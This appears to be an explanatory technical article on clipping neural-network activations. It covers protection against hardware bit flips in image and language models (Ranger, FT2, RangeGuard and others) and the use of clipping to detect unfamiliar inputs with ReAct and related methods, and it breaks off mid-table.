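When a bad weight pushes a whole feature map past the limit, Ranger leaves the map filled with the highest permitted value, so later layers receive a strong signal at every position. Setting the out-of-range values to zero instead removes the map. Networks still work well with a filter missing, which is also why engineers can delete many filters to make a network smaller.

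When Chen and colleagues tried zero on VGG-16, the network misclassified three of five images. This may not contradict the good results with zero, because they describe the damage as a loss in the original model's accuracy, which suggests that they injected no faults. Zeroing could then have affected only images with legitimate values beyond the limits, and VGG-16 had only five of those among 50,000 validation images. If those were the five images tested, zeroing would lose three correct answers in 50,000, a small loss where weight faults are likely. Chen and colleagues do not identify the images, so anyone choosing between the two methods should count how often legitimate values exceed the limits on their own data.

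### A safety case built on range checks

Carmakers and other manufacturers must argue to regulators that a system is acceptably safe, and a safety case is the structured form of that argument. Geissler and colleagues built a prototype around the formula

risk = sum over fault types of P(failure) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))] × severity

Clipping can't change how often faults occur, so any evidence that it helps has to concern the other three terms. The sum in brackets can slightly overestimate the chance of a miss. If the system can correct only the faults it detects, the exact chance is 1 − P(detection) × P(mitigation), which is never larger than the sum.

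To test detection, they flipped single bits, at any position, and checked whether out-of-range activations coincided with wrong answers. In ResNet-50, when a flipped weight left all activations in range, the answer was wrong about 5 times in 100,000. The range check caught 99.7% of the weight faults that caused silent errors, and 99.7% of its alarms for weight faults came with a wrong answer. For flipped activations in VGG-16, only 82% of alarms came with a wrong answer. In the rest, the network gave the right answer despite an out-of-range value. These false alarms matter little if the system clips the value and continues, but if each alarm stopped a vehicle, almost one stop in five would be needless.

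The researchers also measured the severity of errors on traffic-camera images in 11 classes. They counted an error as dangerous if the network mistook an object for something less vulnerable, such as a pedestrian for a car or for empty background. Flipped activations most often changed the answer to "background", so a larger share of the resulting errors was dangerous. Clipping reduced dangerous and harmless errors in about the same proportion, so the remaining errors were no worse on average than those it removed.

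The safety case treats NaN and infinity separately. The system can detect these values, so they are not silent errors, but clipping can't repair them. The safety case therefore relies on a backup classifier or a second run to take over. With ten weight faults, range restriction reduced the share of ResNet-50 runs interrupted by these values from 15% to 0.2%. The share was still 22% for VGG-16 and 26% for AlexNet, so a vehicle with either network would often need its backup.

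### Limits learned for each neuron

FitAct, a 2021 method that learns a separate limit for every neuron, did much better than layer-wide limits when many weight bits flipped at once. At three flips per million bits, Ghavami and colleagues measured 90.28% accuracy for VGG-16 with FitAct and 61.63% with the layer-wide limits of Hoang and colleagues. Ranger gave almost no protection at that rate.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones for Ranger, because the experiments flipped very different numbers of bits. Chen and colleagues flipped one bit in a computed value and assumed that error-correcting memory protected the weights. A ResNet-50 for small images has about 23.5 million parameters, so three flips per million bits means more than 2,000 flipped bits in its weights at once. At that rate, values held at a high shared limit add up across the network, and it helps to give each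 neuron a low limit and set outliers to zero. On the ground, cosmic rays alone would not flip that many bits between two reloads of a model, so the comparison is more relevant to failing memory, or to chips that run at very low voltage to save power.

ProAct, a method from 2024, reduces the overhead of separate limits. It uses them only in the last layer, sets one limit for each of the other layers, and trains the limits in stages instead of all at once.

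### ImageNet and 8-bit networks

Much of the early evidence on weight faults came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. In *Self-Supervised Pretraining and Quantization for Fault Tolerant Neural Networks* (2025), Milazzo, Fosson and colleagues repeated the tests on satellite images and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, the tuned limits of Hoang and colleagues clearly lowered accuracy even without faults. In some parts of a conventionally trained ResNet-50, more than 10% of activations exceeded those limits. The limits are tuned for the best average accuracy over a range of fault rates, so they protect the network at high rates but clip correct activations at low ones. An engineer who expects few faults should therefore tune for low fault rates or use the recorded maximum as the limit.

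The training method also made a large difference. When activations beyond the recorded maximum were set to zero and three in every ten million bits were flipped, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 classified only 1.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly. A version first trained on unlabeled images, using a method called DINO, reached 35.5%. Milazzo and colleagues attribute the gain to a narrower range of activations, which makes faulty values easier to tell from normal ones.

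Storing numbers in 8 bits helped more than any of the clipping methods. An 8-bit format typically divides the normal range into 256 evenly spaced levels, so flipping the top bit moves a value by half the range, and no flip can push it outside. The 8-bit networks in the same study kept nearly all of their accuracy at up to 10 flips per 100,000 bits, while every 32-bit network had dropped to chance at 3 per 100,000, with or without clipping. However, converting a network to 8 bits can reduce its accuracy even without faults. On one set of satellite images, accuracy fell to 25.52%.

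Clipping adds little to an 8-bit network because such networks already clip activations to nearly the same limits, as Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. Most of the remaining risk comes from the few numbers that stay in 32 bits, mainly the biases, the constants that each neuron adds to the weighted sum of its inputs.

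Designers can also build the limits into a new network. In *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) took a network that labels every pixel of a road scene and replaced ReLU with each of two functions whose output always lies between 0 and 1. Averaged over parameters and bit positions, a single flip in the 32-bit version changed the labels of 4.21% of pixels with ReLU and 2.55% or 2.30% with the bounded functions. A theoretical analysis, *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), also ranks bounded functions above ReLU for large errors. But the bounded networks needed 1,000 rounds of training instead of 200 and labeled the scenes less accurately. Clipping takes much less computation when the network already exists.

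### What clipping misses

Clipping does not correct errors that stay within the limits. In 16-bit floating point, flipping the leading exponent bit of 8 gives 0.00012, so a strong signal nearly disappears without crossing a limit. Classifiers rarely fail from one such flip, as the rate of 5 in 100,000 for ResNet-50 shows. Networks that predict a steering angle or a distance are more vulnerable, because even a modest error affects the output.

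The last layer is a weak point in classifiers too. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found that a flip in the leading exponent bit of a final-layer bias makes the network predict that class everywhere if the bias is positive, and nowhere if it is negative. Limits in earlier layers can't correct this error, because it arises after them.

Clipping can also handle several simultaneous faults if they are few. With two to five flips in separate values, Chen and colleagues found that clipping cut the error rate of two classifiers from 47.55% to 0.87%, and extra flips barely raised the rate with clipping. In the steering networks, clipping cut the error rate from 58.38% to 6.97%, but the rate with clipping rose with the number of flips. Chen and colleagues assumed that memory corrects its own errors, which is less reliable today. Ko and colleagues note that a single defect in the stacked memory of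 AI chips can corrupt 32 neighboring bits, more than the standard codes can repair. They cite a 54-day training run on 16,384 chips in which uncorrectable memory errors caused 72 interruptions.

In space, flips also accumulate in the weights until the system reloads a clean copy. Ma and Bloom simulated radiation strikes, a third of which hit more than one bit. They train a network so that its weights and activations follow a simple pattern, then use the undamaged values to reconstruct any that break it. In six regression tasks with 8-bit weights, this typically doubled the time a network could run before its error grew by 5%. Unlike clipping, the method can approximately recover the lost values, but it requires special training.

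Clipping also assumes that the chip carries out the right instructions. Chen and colleagues excluded faults in control logic, the circuits that decide which operation runs next and on which data, because these circuits take up a small part of a processor. They also excluded faults that crash the program. A control fault could skip the clipping step, or it could skip a layer or fetch the wrong block of memory and still produce numbers within the limits. Bit flips can also corrupt the stored limits. If a flip turns an upper limit of 10 into a huge number, that limit stops working without any visible sign. Range checks therefore need other safeguards, such as a timer that detects a stalled program and a checksum over the weights and limits.

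## How to correct bit flips in language models

In a large set of simulated faults, clipping activations prevented more than 90% of the wrong answers that bit flips would have caused in language models. It had to cover layers that the methods for image networks leave unprotected, and it needed a faster way to set the limits. The tests used questions that the models already answered correctly, and they simulated faults in only part of the computation.

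Wrong answers caused by bit flips can be hard to spot because many of them read well. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the weights of models that solved competition math problems or wrote code. At low flip rates, most of the bad outputs were grammatical but contained contradictions, wrong derivations or loops. At higher rates, some math answers mixed languages or broke off early, and at still higher rates the models produced meaningless tokens. Wen and colleagues estimate that data-center memory with error correction has one flip per 100 billion to one trillion bits. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, so it would contain about one flipped bit at most, and any damage would most likely be a plausible mistake in reasoning.

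### Why the image-network method falls short

Ranger clips the outputs of activation functions, which protects little of a language model. Most of the model's arithmetic happens in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. Sun and colleagues attribute 94% of Llama2-7B's computation on a 1,024-token text to these layers. Each transformer block has six or seven of them, and only one passes its output directly to an activation function. An error in any of the others can reach the residual stream without being clipped.

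Profiling is also harder. It took up to 217.5 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip and up to 36.7 hours on the newer H100. Clipping to limits profiled on mismatched text also makes some correct answers wrong, even when there is no fault.

Two earlier methods had extended clipping to transformers that process images. *Global Clipper* (Sved, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) added limits to the linear layers inside attention and set out-of-range values and NaN to zero. In the object detector DINO-DETR, this reduced the share of images with faulty detections to nearly zero when a flip hit an activation, and to less than about 3% when it hit a weight. Using zero everywhere worked poorly in a related detector, Lite-DETR. Setting out-of-range values to zero only in the activation functions, and to the nearest limit in the linear layers, reduced its faulty detections from 4.5% to 0.5%.

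The other method, MaxiMals, clips the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers. It comes from *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* (2024), which combined more than 600 hours of simulation with more than 70 hours of experiments on graphics chips in a neutron beam. Neither method covers all the layers that need limits in a language model.

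### Which layers need limits

Sun and colleagues designed FT2 (short for "first token" and "fault tolerance") to clip only the layers where faults do the most harm. To find these layers, they protected all but one linear layer at a time, injected faults throughout the model, and measured how often its answer was wrong. In GPT-J-6B, the error rate was 0.29% to 0.38% when the unprotected layer was non-critical and 0.75% to 1.82% when it was critical.

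Repeating this test for every model would take too long, so they derived a rule from the architecture. A linear layer is critical if no scaling operation or activation function comes between it and the next linear layer. In attention, the model compares "query" and "key" vectors to compute a weight for each earlier token, then uses these weights to average the "value" vectors. The query and key layers are safe under the rule because the model scales the comparison scores, but the value layer is critical.

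| Linear layer | What follows it | Critical | Methods that clip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | Scaled attention scores | No | None |
| Value | Weighted average | Yes | Global Clipper, FT2 |
| Attention output | Residual stream | Yes | MaxiMals, Global Clipper, FT2 |
| First MLP layer (OPT, GPT-J) or gate layer (Llama, Qwen) | Activation function | No | None |
| Up layer (Llama, Qwen) | Multiplication by the gate's output | Yes | FT2 |
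| Last MLP layer, also called the down layer | Residual stream | Yes | MaxiMals, FT2 |

The effect of a bit flip also depends on the usual size of a layer's values. In 16-bit floating point, most of the numbers that a single flip can turn into NaN lie between 1 and 2 in magnitude. These are common in the query, key and first MLP layers. Replacing a NaN with zero does little harm, because the residual stream still carries the output of earlier layers. Critical layers mostly hold values between −1 and 1, and a flip in the leading exponent bit turns these into huge numbers rather than NaN.

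In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found the attention output and last MLP layers especially sensitive, and traced this to the normalization step that follows. Normalization rescales a vector according to the overall size of its coordinates, so one huge value shrinks all the others. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates of size 1 and a fault changes one of them to 32,768. The root mean square, which Llama models divide by, rises from 1 to about 512, and every undamaged coordinate shrinks to about 0.002. If clipping first reduces the faulty value to 20, that coordinate is still wrong, but the divisor is only about 1.05 and the other coordinates barely change.

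### Taking the limits from the prompt

FT2 sets its clipping limits from the prompt itself, so it needs no separate profiling run. As the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, which also produces the first token of the answer, FT2 records the lowest and highest value in each critical layer. It then doubles both and uses them as the limits for clipping that layer's values on all later tokens. These tokens continue the same text, so their values tend to fall in a similar range. The limits for one prompt take up 288 to 512 bytes.

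FT2 sets its limits from each prompt, so a change of topic or language causes less trouble than it does with limits fixed in advance. But it would be a poor defense against jailbreaks, because the attacker's prompt would determine the limits.

Without the doubling, clipping did more harm than good, because one prompt is a very small profiling set. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the model processes another 179 while writing its answer. If every token were equally likely to produce a layer's highest value, that value would have a 64% chance (179/279) of occurring during the answer. Most protected layers would then clip at least one legitimate value, even in runs where the injected fault was harmless.

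Values beyond the doubled limits are clipped to the nearest limit rather than set to zero, because some layers produce legitimate values in the thousands, which zeroing would erase. NaN is set to zero because it carries no information about the correct size. The large legitimate values also widen the limits, which lets some faults through. In 16-bit floating point, flipping the leading exponent bit can turn 0.05 into 3,277. If the same layer reached 2,000 on the prompt, its doubled limit is 4,000, so the faulty value passes.

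### What FT2 achieved

Sun and colleagues tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters, from the OPT, GPT-J, Llama, Vicuna and Qwen families. They used questions with definite answers from SQuAD 2.0 and XTREME, and math word problems from GSM8K, which they gave only to the two models that were good enough at math. Each fault was one random bit flip, two flips, or one flip in an exponent bit. Across all experiments they injected more than 11 million faults, at most one per answer, and counted an error only if the meaning of the answer became wrong.

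FT2 reduced silent data corruption by 92.92% on average and added 3.42% to the running time, or 8.91% at worst. Its remaining error rate averaged 0.25%, compared with 0.81% for MaxiMals, 2.61% for Global Clipper and 2.83% for Ranger. Profiling a fifth of the training data instead of using the prompt would have lowered FT2's rate only to 0.204%, so using the prompt sacrifices little protection. MaxiMals did well on the older architectures but poorly on Llama2 and Qwen2, where it leaves the up layers unprotected.

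The comparison depends on Sun and colleagues' own versions of the other three methods. The code for MaxiMals and Global Clipper was not public, and both were designed for images. Sun and colleagues also describe Global Clipper as covering only linear layers in attention, but the original also clips activation functions. Clipping those too would probably not change the ranking, since Ranger clips them and had the highest error rate of the four methods.

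A bigger limitation is that each test used only 50 questions, all of which every model answered correctly without faults. With 500 faults per question, the results are precise for those questions but are weaker evidence about others. Faults may more easily change a model's answers to questions it only just gets right, and the selection probably left out many of those.

The same 50 inputs give only a rough idea of how much harm false clips do. With FT2, OPT-2.7B gave wrong answers in 0.27% of runs on XTREME with exponent flips. If clipping alone had spoiled even one of the 50 answers, nearly every run on that question would have failed and the rate would have been about 2%. So false clips probably spoiled none of them. But with zero failures in 50 questions, the failure rate on similar questions could still be up to 6%, at 95% confidence. Because faults are rare in practice, even a much lower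 rate of errors from false clips could outweigh the benefit of clipping. Ruling that out would take thousands of questions with no fault injected.

### Faults before the answer begins

FT2 has no limits to apply until the first token is complete, so it only corrects NaN during the first pass. Sun and colleagues argue this is safe. The first pass took 0.6% to 8.33% of the running time on an A100, so most faults would strike later. When they injected faults only into this pass and corrected NaN, OPT-6.7B gave wrong answers in at most 0.41% of runs. Without protection, faults at any point in the run caused wrong answers in 2.62% to 8.56% of runs, depending on the fault type. The first token is often a filler word such as "the", and the model can recover if that token is wrong.

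In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected single bit flips into three models on 13 tasks and found the first token especially vulnerable. In multiple-choice tasks such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the first token is the answer. The accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on BoolQ fell from 84.00% to 79.35% when a fault hit the computation of the first token, but did not fall when the fault came later.

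The results for longer answers were mixed. On GSM8K, average accuracy was nearly the same with faults in the first token (59.97%) as with faults in later ones (60.47%). On HumanEval, a programming test, it was 38.48% with first-token faults, 41.99% with later faults and 42.43% without faults. Some of the later faults may have struck after the model had finished its solution, which would make the later tokens look safer than they are.

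The two groups also defined the first-token stage differently. Huang and colleagues separated prompt processing from a short final step that handles only the last prompt token and produces the first token of the answer. The 79.35% comes from faults in that final step; faults during prompt processing left accuracy at 82.71%. Sun and colleagues treated both as one pass, in which a random fault will usually hit one of the earlier prompt tokens, and they corrected NaN. Their assumption is therefore reasonable for long answers, but it fails for a model that replies with one word, such as a content filter, because the answer is complete before FT2 has any limits.

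Xie and colleagues found that errors while a model processes the prompt hurt summaries and math answers more than errors while it writes the answer. The model stores intermediate results from the prompt and reuses them for every later token, so one error can affect the whole answer. However, errors in their experiments occurred at a fixed rate per bit, so part of the difference may reflect how much computation each stage involves.

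One remedy is to compute the first token twice and start over if the results differ. Huang and colleagues reuse the stored results from the prompt, so the second computation delays the first token by 3.37%. The check caught 82.20% of the harmful faults in the prompt and first-token stages. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the stored results, so both computations produced the same wrong token. FT2 could use this check until its own limits are ready.

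### Faults that never cross a limit

FT2's tests covered only the outputs of linear layers inside the transformer blocks. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in individual GPU instructions. One flip crashed the program or changed the output in 21.7% of runs, averaged over six small models. Most of the crashes came from invalid memory addresses or similar errors, which clipping cannot prevent.

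The researchers also traced the causes of 200 silent errors. In 89% of cases a number had the wrong value, often by a huge factor. In one example, a flip turned a value of roughly 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. The other 11% came from wrong addresses, which can make a program read the wrong data or store a correct number in the wrong place. A range check can miss these errors because the numbers involved may look normal.

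The layer that turns the final vector into a score for each possible token was the most vulnerable component in all six models. FT2's tests left it out. Computing the last layer twice takes little extra computation in an image classifier, but much more in a language model, which scores every token in its vocabulary. Llama3.2-1B has 128,256 possible tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers, so this layer uses about 263 million weights, roughly a fifth of the model's 1.23 billion.

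Checksums can catch errors that stay within the limits. They work because multiplying the sum of a matrix's rows by the weights gives the same result as multiplying each row by the weights and then adding up the outputs. For example, the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), multiplied by the weights (5, 6), give 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The sum of the rows is (4, 6), and multiplying it by the same weights also gives 56. If a fault turns the 39 into 35, the outputs add up to 52 instead of 56, which reveals the error.

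A checksum only detects the error, so the system must then repeat the calculation. Xie and colleagues use a circuit that triggers a repeat only when the errors are large or frequent enough to make the model perform worse. The circuit adds 1.42% to the chip's circuit area and 1.79% to its power use. Huang and colleagues use ordinary chips and check only the most sensitive matrix multiplications, about 31% to 32% of the total. They estimate that this recovers 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults. Clipping is simpler to add to an existing model, but checksums suit systems where even modest errors matter.

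Huang and colleagues also tried computing the down layers with 8-bit numbers, since 8-bit formats limit the size of errors. For Phi on BoolQ, accuracy with a first-token fault rose 2.39 points, from 79.35% to 81.74%, but accuracy without faults fell 1.07 points, from 84.00% to 82.93%. The change therefore raises average accuracy only if more than about 31% of runs have such a fault, which is far more than on any normal machine.

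### Range checks inside the memory

RangeGuard, the method that stores check bits for each value's interval, corrects faults in memory, which FT2's tests assumed the hardware would handle. Ko and colleagues give an example with four intervals, based on a number's magnitude:

| Original magnitude | Replacement after a detected fault |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 8 or more | 8 |

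In bfloat16, flipping the leading exponent bit of 3 turns it into a number extremely close to zero. Clipping would leave that number unchanged because it is within the normal range. RangeGuard recovers the original interval from the check bits and replaces the damaged value with 2. It doesn't change undamaged values, however large, because they are still in the intervals they had when the computer stored them. But if a value of 3,000 were damaged, RangeGuard would replace it with 8 under this table, so the choice of intervals matters for models with very large activations.

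RangeGuard's check bits can correct two damaged 32-bit sections in each 256-bit block of memory. Ko and colleagues simulated realistic clusters of memory errors and measured accuracy on multiple-choice science questions. Llama-3.1-8B began to fail at around one flipped bit per ten billion without protection, but with RangeGuard it stayed close to its normal accuracy up to one per ten million, a thousand times that rate. On a simulated graphics chip, RangeGuard slowed programs by 0.008% on average.

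RangeGuard requires a new memory controller, so owners of existing chips cannot install it. FT2 runs as ordinary software. A system exposed to faults in memory and computation could use both.

### Training a model to tolerate faults

A model can also learn to work around faults if they occur throughout its training. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of language models with about 8 million to 930 million parameters. During training and testing, they set random blocks of four numbers in the matrix multiplications to zero. This imitates a proposed low-voltage chip that detects its own arithmetic errors and discards the affected products.

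To measure the cost of the faults, they compared each model with ordinary models running on reliable hardware. If a model with N parameters trained under faults performs as well as an ordinary model with η parameters, it retains a share η/N of its capacity. For models with unlimited training data, the fitted curve over the sizes they tested is

ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²

where n is the logarithm of the model's size relative to a fixed reference size, and the coefficients depend on the fault rate. The share falls at first, reaches its lowest point at n = c₁/(2c₂), and then rises. Beyond that point, larger models lose a smaller fraction of their capacity to faults. McCourt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn an efficient error-correcting code instead of merely keeping extra copies of information.

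Ordinary models did much worse under the same faults. At high enough fault rates, training them on more data made their predictions less accurate. But a model trained to tolerate faults needs more data to reach the same performance, and the extra amount grows with the fault rate.

No one knows whether the trend continues in commercial models. The largest model in the experiments had under a billion parameters, and McCourt and colleagues estimate that extending the experiments to about 100 billion would take around 100 million GPU-hours. The simulated faults were also milder than a flipped exponent bit, because the simulated chip removes bad results before they become huge numbers. The experiments therefore do not show that a model trained this way could run without clipping on today's chips.

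## How to use clipping to detect unfamiliar inputs

Image classifiers are often confident even when a picture shows something outside their classes. ReAct helps detect such pictures by clipping the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer and using the clipped values to score how familiar the image looks. In networks trained on ImageNet, ReAct nearly halved the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones. It helps much less in networks trained on small images, and its benefit on newer network designs varies.

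### Scoring how familiar an input looks

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits l₁ to l_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(l_k) / (exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_K))

The simplest familiarity score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Another is the energy score:

energy score = log(exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_K))

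When one class dominates, the energy score is slightly above that class's logit. With either score, the detector accepts an input above a chosen threshold and rejects one below it. (Some papers define energy with the opposite sign.)

Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy score but not the MSP, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, logits of (6, 1, 0) and (12, 7, 6) both give an MSP of 0.991, but their energy scores are 6.01 and 12.01. The energy score therefore keeps information about how strongly the network responded, the information that clipping alters most.

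Researchers usually report two measures of a detector. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. Lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. Some benchmarks treat the unfamiliar inputs as the positives, which changes the meaning of FPR95 but leaves AUROC the same.

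### How ReAct works

To set the limit c, an engineer runs ordinary images through the network, pools all activations of the second-to-last layer, and takes their 90th percentile. For each new image, the detector replaces every activation z in that layer with min(z, c), computes the logits from the clipped values, and compares their energy score with the threshold.

Suppose this layer has four neurons and the network has two classes. The logit of class A is twice the sum of the first two activations, and the logit of class B is twice the sum of the last two. The limit is 1.

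| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (1.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2) | (2.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2) |
| Logits | 4.2 and 0.6 | 5.2 and 1.0 |
| Energy score | 4.23 | 5.21 |
| Clipped activations | (1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2) | (1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2) |
| Logits after clipping | 3.8 and 0.6 | 2.2 and 1.0 |
| Energy score after clipping | 3.84 | 2.46 |

Before clipping, the unfamiliar image scores as more familiar than the familiar one because a single neuron fires strongly for class A. Clipping lowers the unfamiliar image's energy score by 2.75 and the familiar image's by only 0.39, so a threshold of 3 then separates them.

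The energy score counts any large contribution to a logit as evidence that the image belongs to that class, so a sharp peak raises the score even though the peak is itself a sign that something is unusual. Clipping improves detection by limiting this effect. A detector that looked for peaks directly would need the unclipped values.

### Why unfamiliar images produce peaks

The peaks that Sun and colleagues found in the second-to-last layer come partly from batch normalization, which rescales a neuron's values using their mean and standard deviation in the training data. If a neuron's values had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in training, a value of 2 becomes 0. If an unfamiliar kind of image typically produces a value of 4, which is 4 standard deviations above the mean, later layers receive a very strong signal.

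To test this explanation, the researchers recomputed the means and standard deviations on a batch of unfamiliar images, which removed the peaks. For plant photos from the iNaturalist collection, AUROC rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct. A real detector can't do this, because it would have to know in advance which images are unfamiliar. Networks with weight or group normalization showed similar peaks, so batch normalization is not the whole cause. ReAct lowered FPR95 for these networks too, from 50.34% to 26.80% with weight normalization and from 66.28% to 51.58% with group normalization.

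The paper also gives a condition under which clipping lowers unfamiliar activations more. It models activations as a bell curve with its peak at μ, a spread of σ and a skewness parameter ε, with negative values cut off at zero. For familiar images ε is 0, and for unfamiliar ones it is negative, which gives the curve a longer right tail. With d = c − μ, clipping reduces the average activation by

(1 − ε)² σ φ(d / ((1 − ε)σ)) − (1 − ε) d [1 − Φ(d / ((1 − ε)σ))]

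where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. With μ = 0.5, c = 1 and σ = 0.5, the reduction is 0.042 when ε is 0 and 0.137 when ε is −0.4. Doubling the spread to 1 without any skew gives 0.198. Clipping therefore has a larger effect on unfamiliar images if their activations are more spread out or more skewed to the right.

The logits also fall if the weights leading to each class have a positive sum. The experiments did not require this condition, but adding a constant to all the weights to meet it improved detection further.

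The theory concerns averages, and a larger gap between two averages does not guarantee better detection. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that multiplying every activation by a large number would also widen the gap, without making the two groups easier to tell apart. The evidence for ReAct is therefore mainly experimental.

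### What ReAct achieved

Sun and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on images of plants, outdoor scenes and textures that match none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With the energy score, ReAct cut the average FPR95 from 58.41% to 31.43% and raised the average AUROC from 86.17% to 92.95%. FPR95 improved most for the plants, falling from 55.72% to 20.38%, and least for the textures, falling from 53.72% to 47.30%. With MSP as the score, ReAct cut the average FPR95 from 66.95% to 58.28%.

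The percentile matters a great deal:

| Limit | FPR95 | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.41% | 75.08% |
| 99th percentile | 44.57% | 75.12% |
| 95th percentile | 35.39% | 74.76% |
| 90th percentile | 31.43% | 73.75% |
| 80th percentile | 41.51% | 71.93% |
| 65th percentile | 74.62% | 67.14% |

Clipping at the 99th percentile gives half the benefit with no loss of accuracy. Clipping below the 90th removes so much of the ordinary signal that detection gets worse again. The researchers chose the percentile using images of random noise, so they did not need examples of the unfamiliar images they later tested.

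Clipping in earlier layers made detection worse than no clipping. Clipping after the first of ResNet-50's four blocks of layers raised FPR95 to 84.83%. Early layers respond to edges and simple patterns, which familiar and unfamiliar images share.

The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, where FPR95 fell from 35.60% to 32.91%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 71.93% to 59.61%.

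Even the detector with the best ImageNet result would raise many false alarms if unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar. With an FPR95 of 31.43%, the detector would catch about 69 of them but also reject 495 of the 9,900 familiar images, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

### Suppressing low values, pruning and rescaling

ReAct changes only high activations. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, asked which function g would separate the two groups best while changing familiar activations as little as possible. They minimize

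E_in[(g(z) − z)²] − 2λ(E_in[g(z)] − E_out[g(z)])

where E_in and E_out are averages over familiar and unfamiliar activations, and λ sets how much separation counts. Minimizing this separately for each value z gives

g(z) = z + λ(1 − p_out(z)/p_in(z))

where p_in(z) and p_out(z) are the densities of that value in familiar and unfamiliar images. If a value is twice as common in unfamiliar images, the function lowers it by λ. If it is half as common, the function raises it by λ/2.

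On ImageNet, very low and very high activations were both more common in unfamiliar images. VRA therefore sets activations below a lower threshold to zero and clips those above an upper one. The lower threshold is at least the median, so VRA zeroes at least half of the activations. It reduced the average FPR95 of ResNet-50 to 25.49%, and a version that also adds a constant to the middle values reduced it to 23.31%. Most of the gain over ReAct came from textures, where FPR95 was 21.47% with basic VRA and 47.30% with ReAct. On the two sets of scenes, basic VRA did slightly worse than ReAct.

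ASH and SCALE don't need recorded limits, because they compare each activation with the others from the same image. ASH sets the smallest activations to zero. Its most successful version, ASH-S, then multiplies the rest by exp(r), where r is the sum of all activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. SCALE multiplies all activations by a factor calculated the same way.

Zhao and colleagues divided the range of activations into intervals and calculated the best multiplier for each. The resulting function closely resembled ReAct and VRA. They also found that discarding only the top and bottom 0.1% of values considerably improved detection on ResNet-50.

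### Results on independent benchmarks

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly 40 methods under the same rules. It divided unfamiliar images into "near" ones, which are hard to tell from the known classes, and "far" ones, which are easier. It tuned each method on kinds of unfamiliar images that did not appear in the final test.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, energy score | AUROC, ReAct |
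|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 87.58% | 87.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.21% | 90.42% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 82.50% | 81.87% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 90.86% | 92.31% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near | 75.89% | 77.38% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far | 89.47% | 93.67% |

On ImageNet, ReAct clearly helps detect far images, which are very different from the training classes, but it adds only 1.5 points for near images, which resemble them. It doesn't help on CIFAR-10, where the small drops are within the variation between training runs. The smaller gain for near images fits the explanation based on peaks, since an unfamiliar dog breed will activate much the same neurons as the familiar ones.

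The benchmark also showed that many detectors reject known classes as unfamiliar when the image quality or style changes, as with a blurry photo of a dog. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected photos of the known classes to the familiar images, the AUROC of most methods on near images fell by more than 10 points. None of these tests include images altered to fool the detector, which is a harder problem.

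Later results on small images are mixed. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) combined ReAct with nine scores on two convolutional networks, VGG-13 and ResNet-18. It measured how many wrong answers a detector lets through, averaged over all thresholds. ReAct made the average result worse for all nine scores on both networks, although it moved some scores into the leading group on CIFAR-100 and a related dataset. The study clipped activations before the last pooling step, so a peak in one small part of an image could be clipped. ReAct normally clips after pooling, which may explain some of the difference from earlier results.

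Clipping can still improve newer detectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) introduced an angle-based score with an average FPR95 of 25.04% on ImageNet, better than ReAct's 31.43%. Adding ReAct's clipping to the angle-based score lowered its FPR95 to 20.36%.

### How the network's design changes the result

Most of these methods were first developed on convolutional networks that use ReLU, whose activations are never negative. Many newer networks have no ReLU before the last layer. Zhao and colleagues compared methods on three such designs: two transformers, ViT and Swin, and the MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The table gives AUROC averaged over eight sets of unfamiliar images, for networks trained on ImageNet. ReAct, VRA and ASH-S all use the energy score.

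| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 | Swin-S | MLP-Mixer-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
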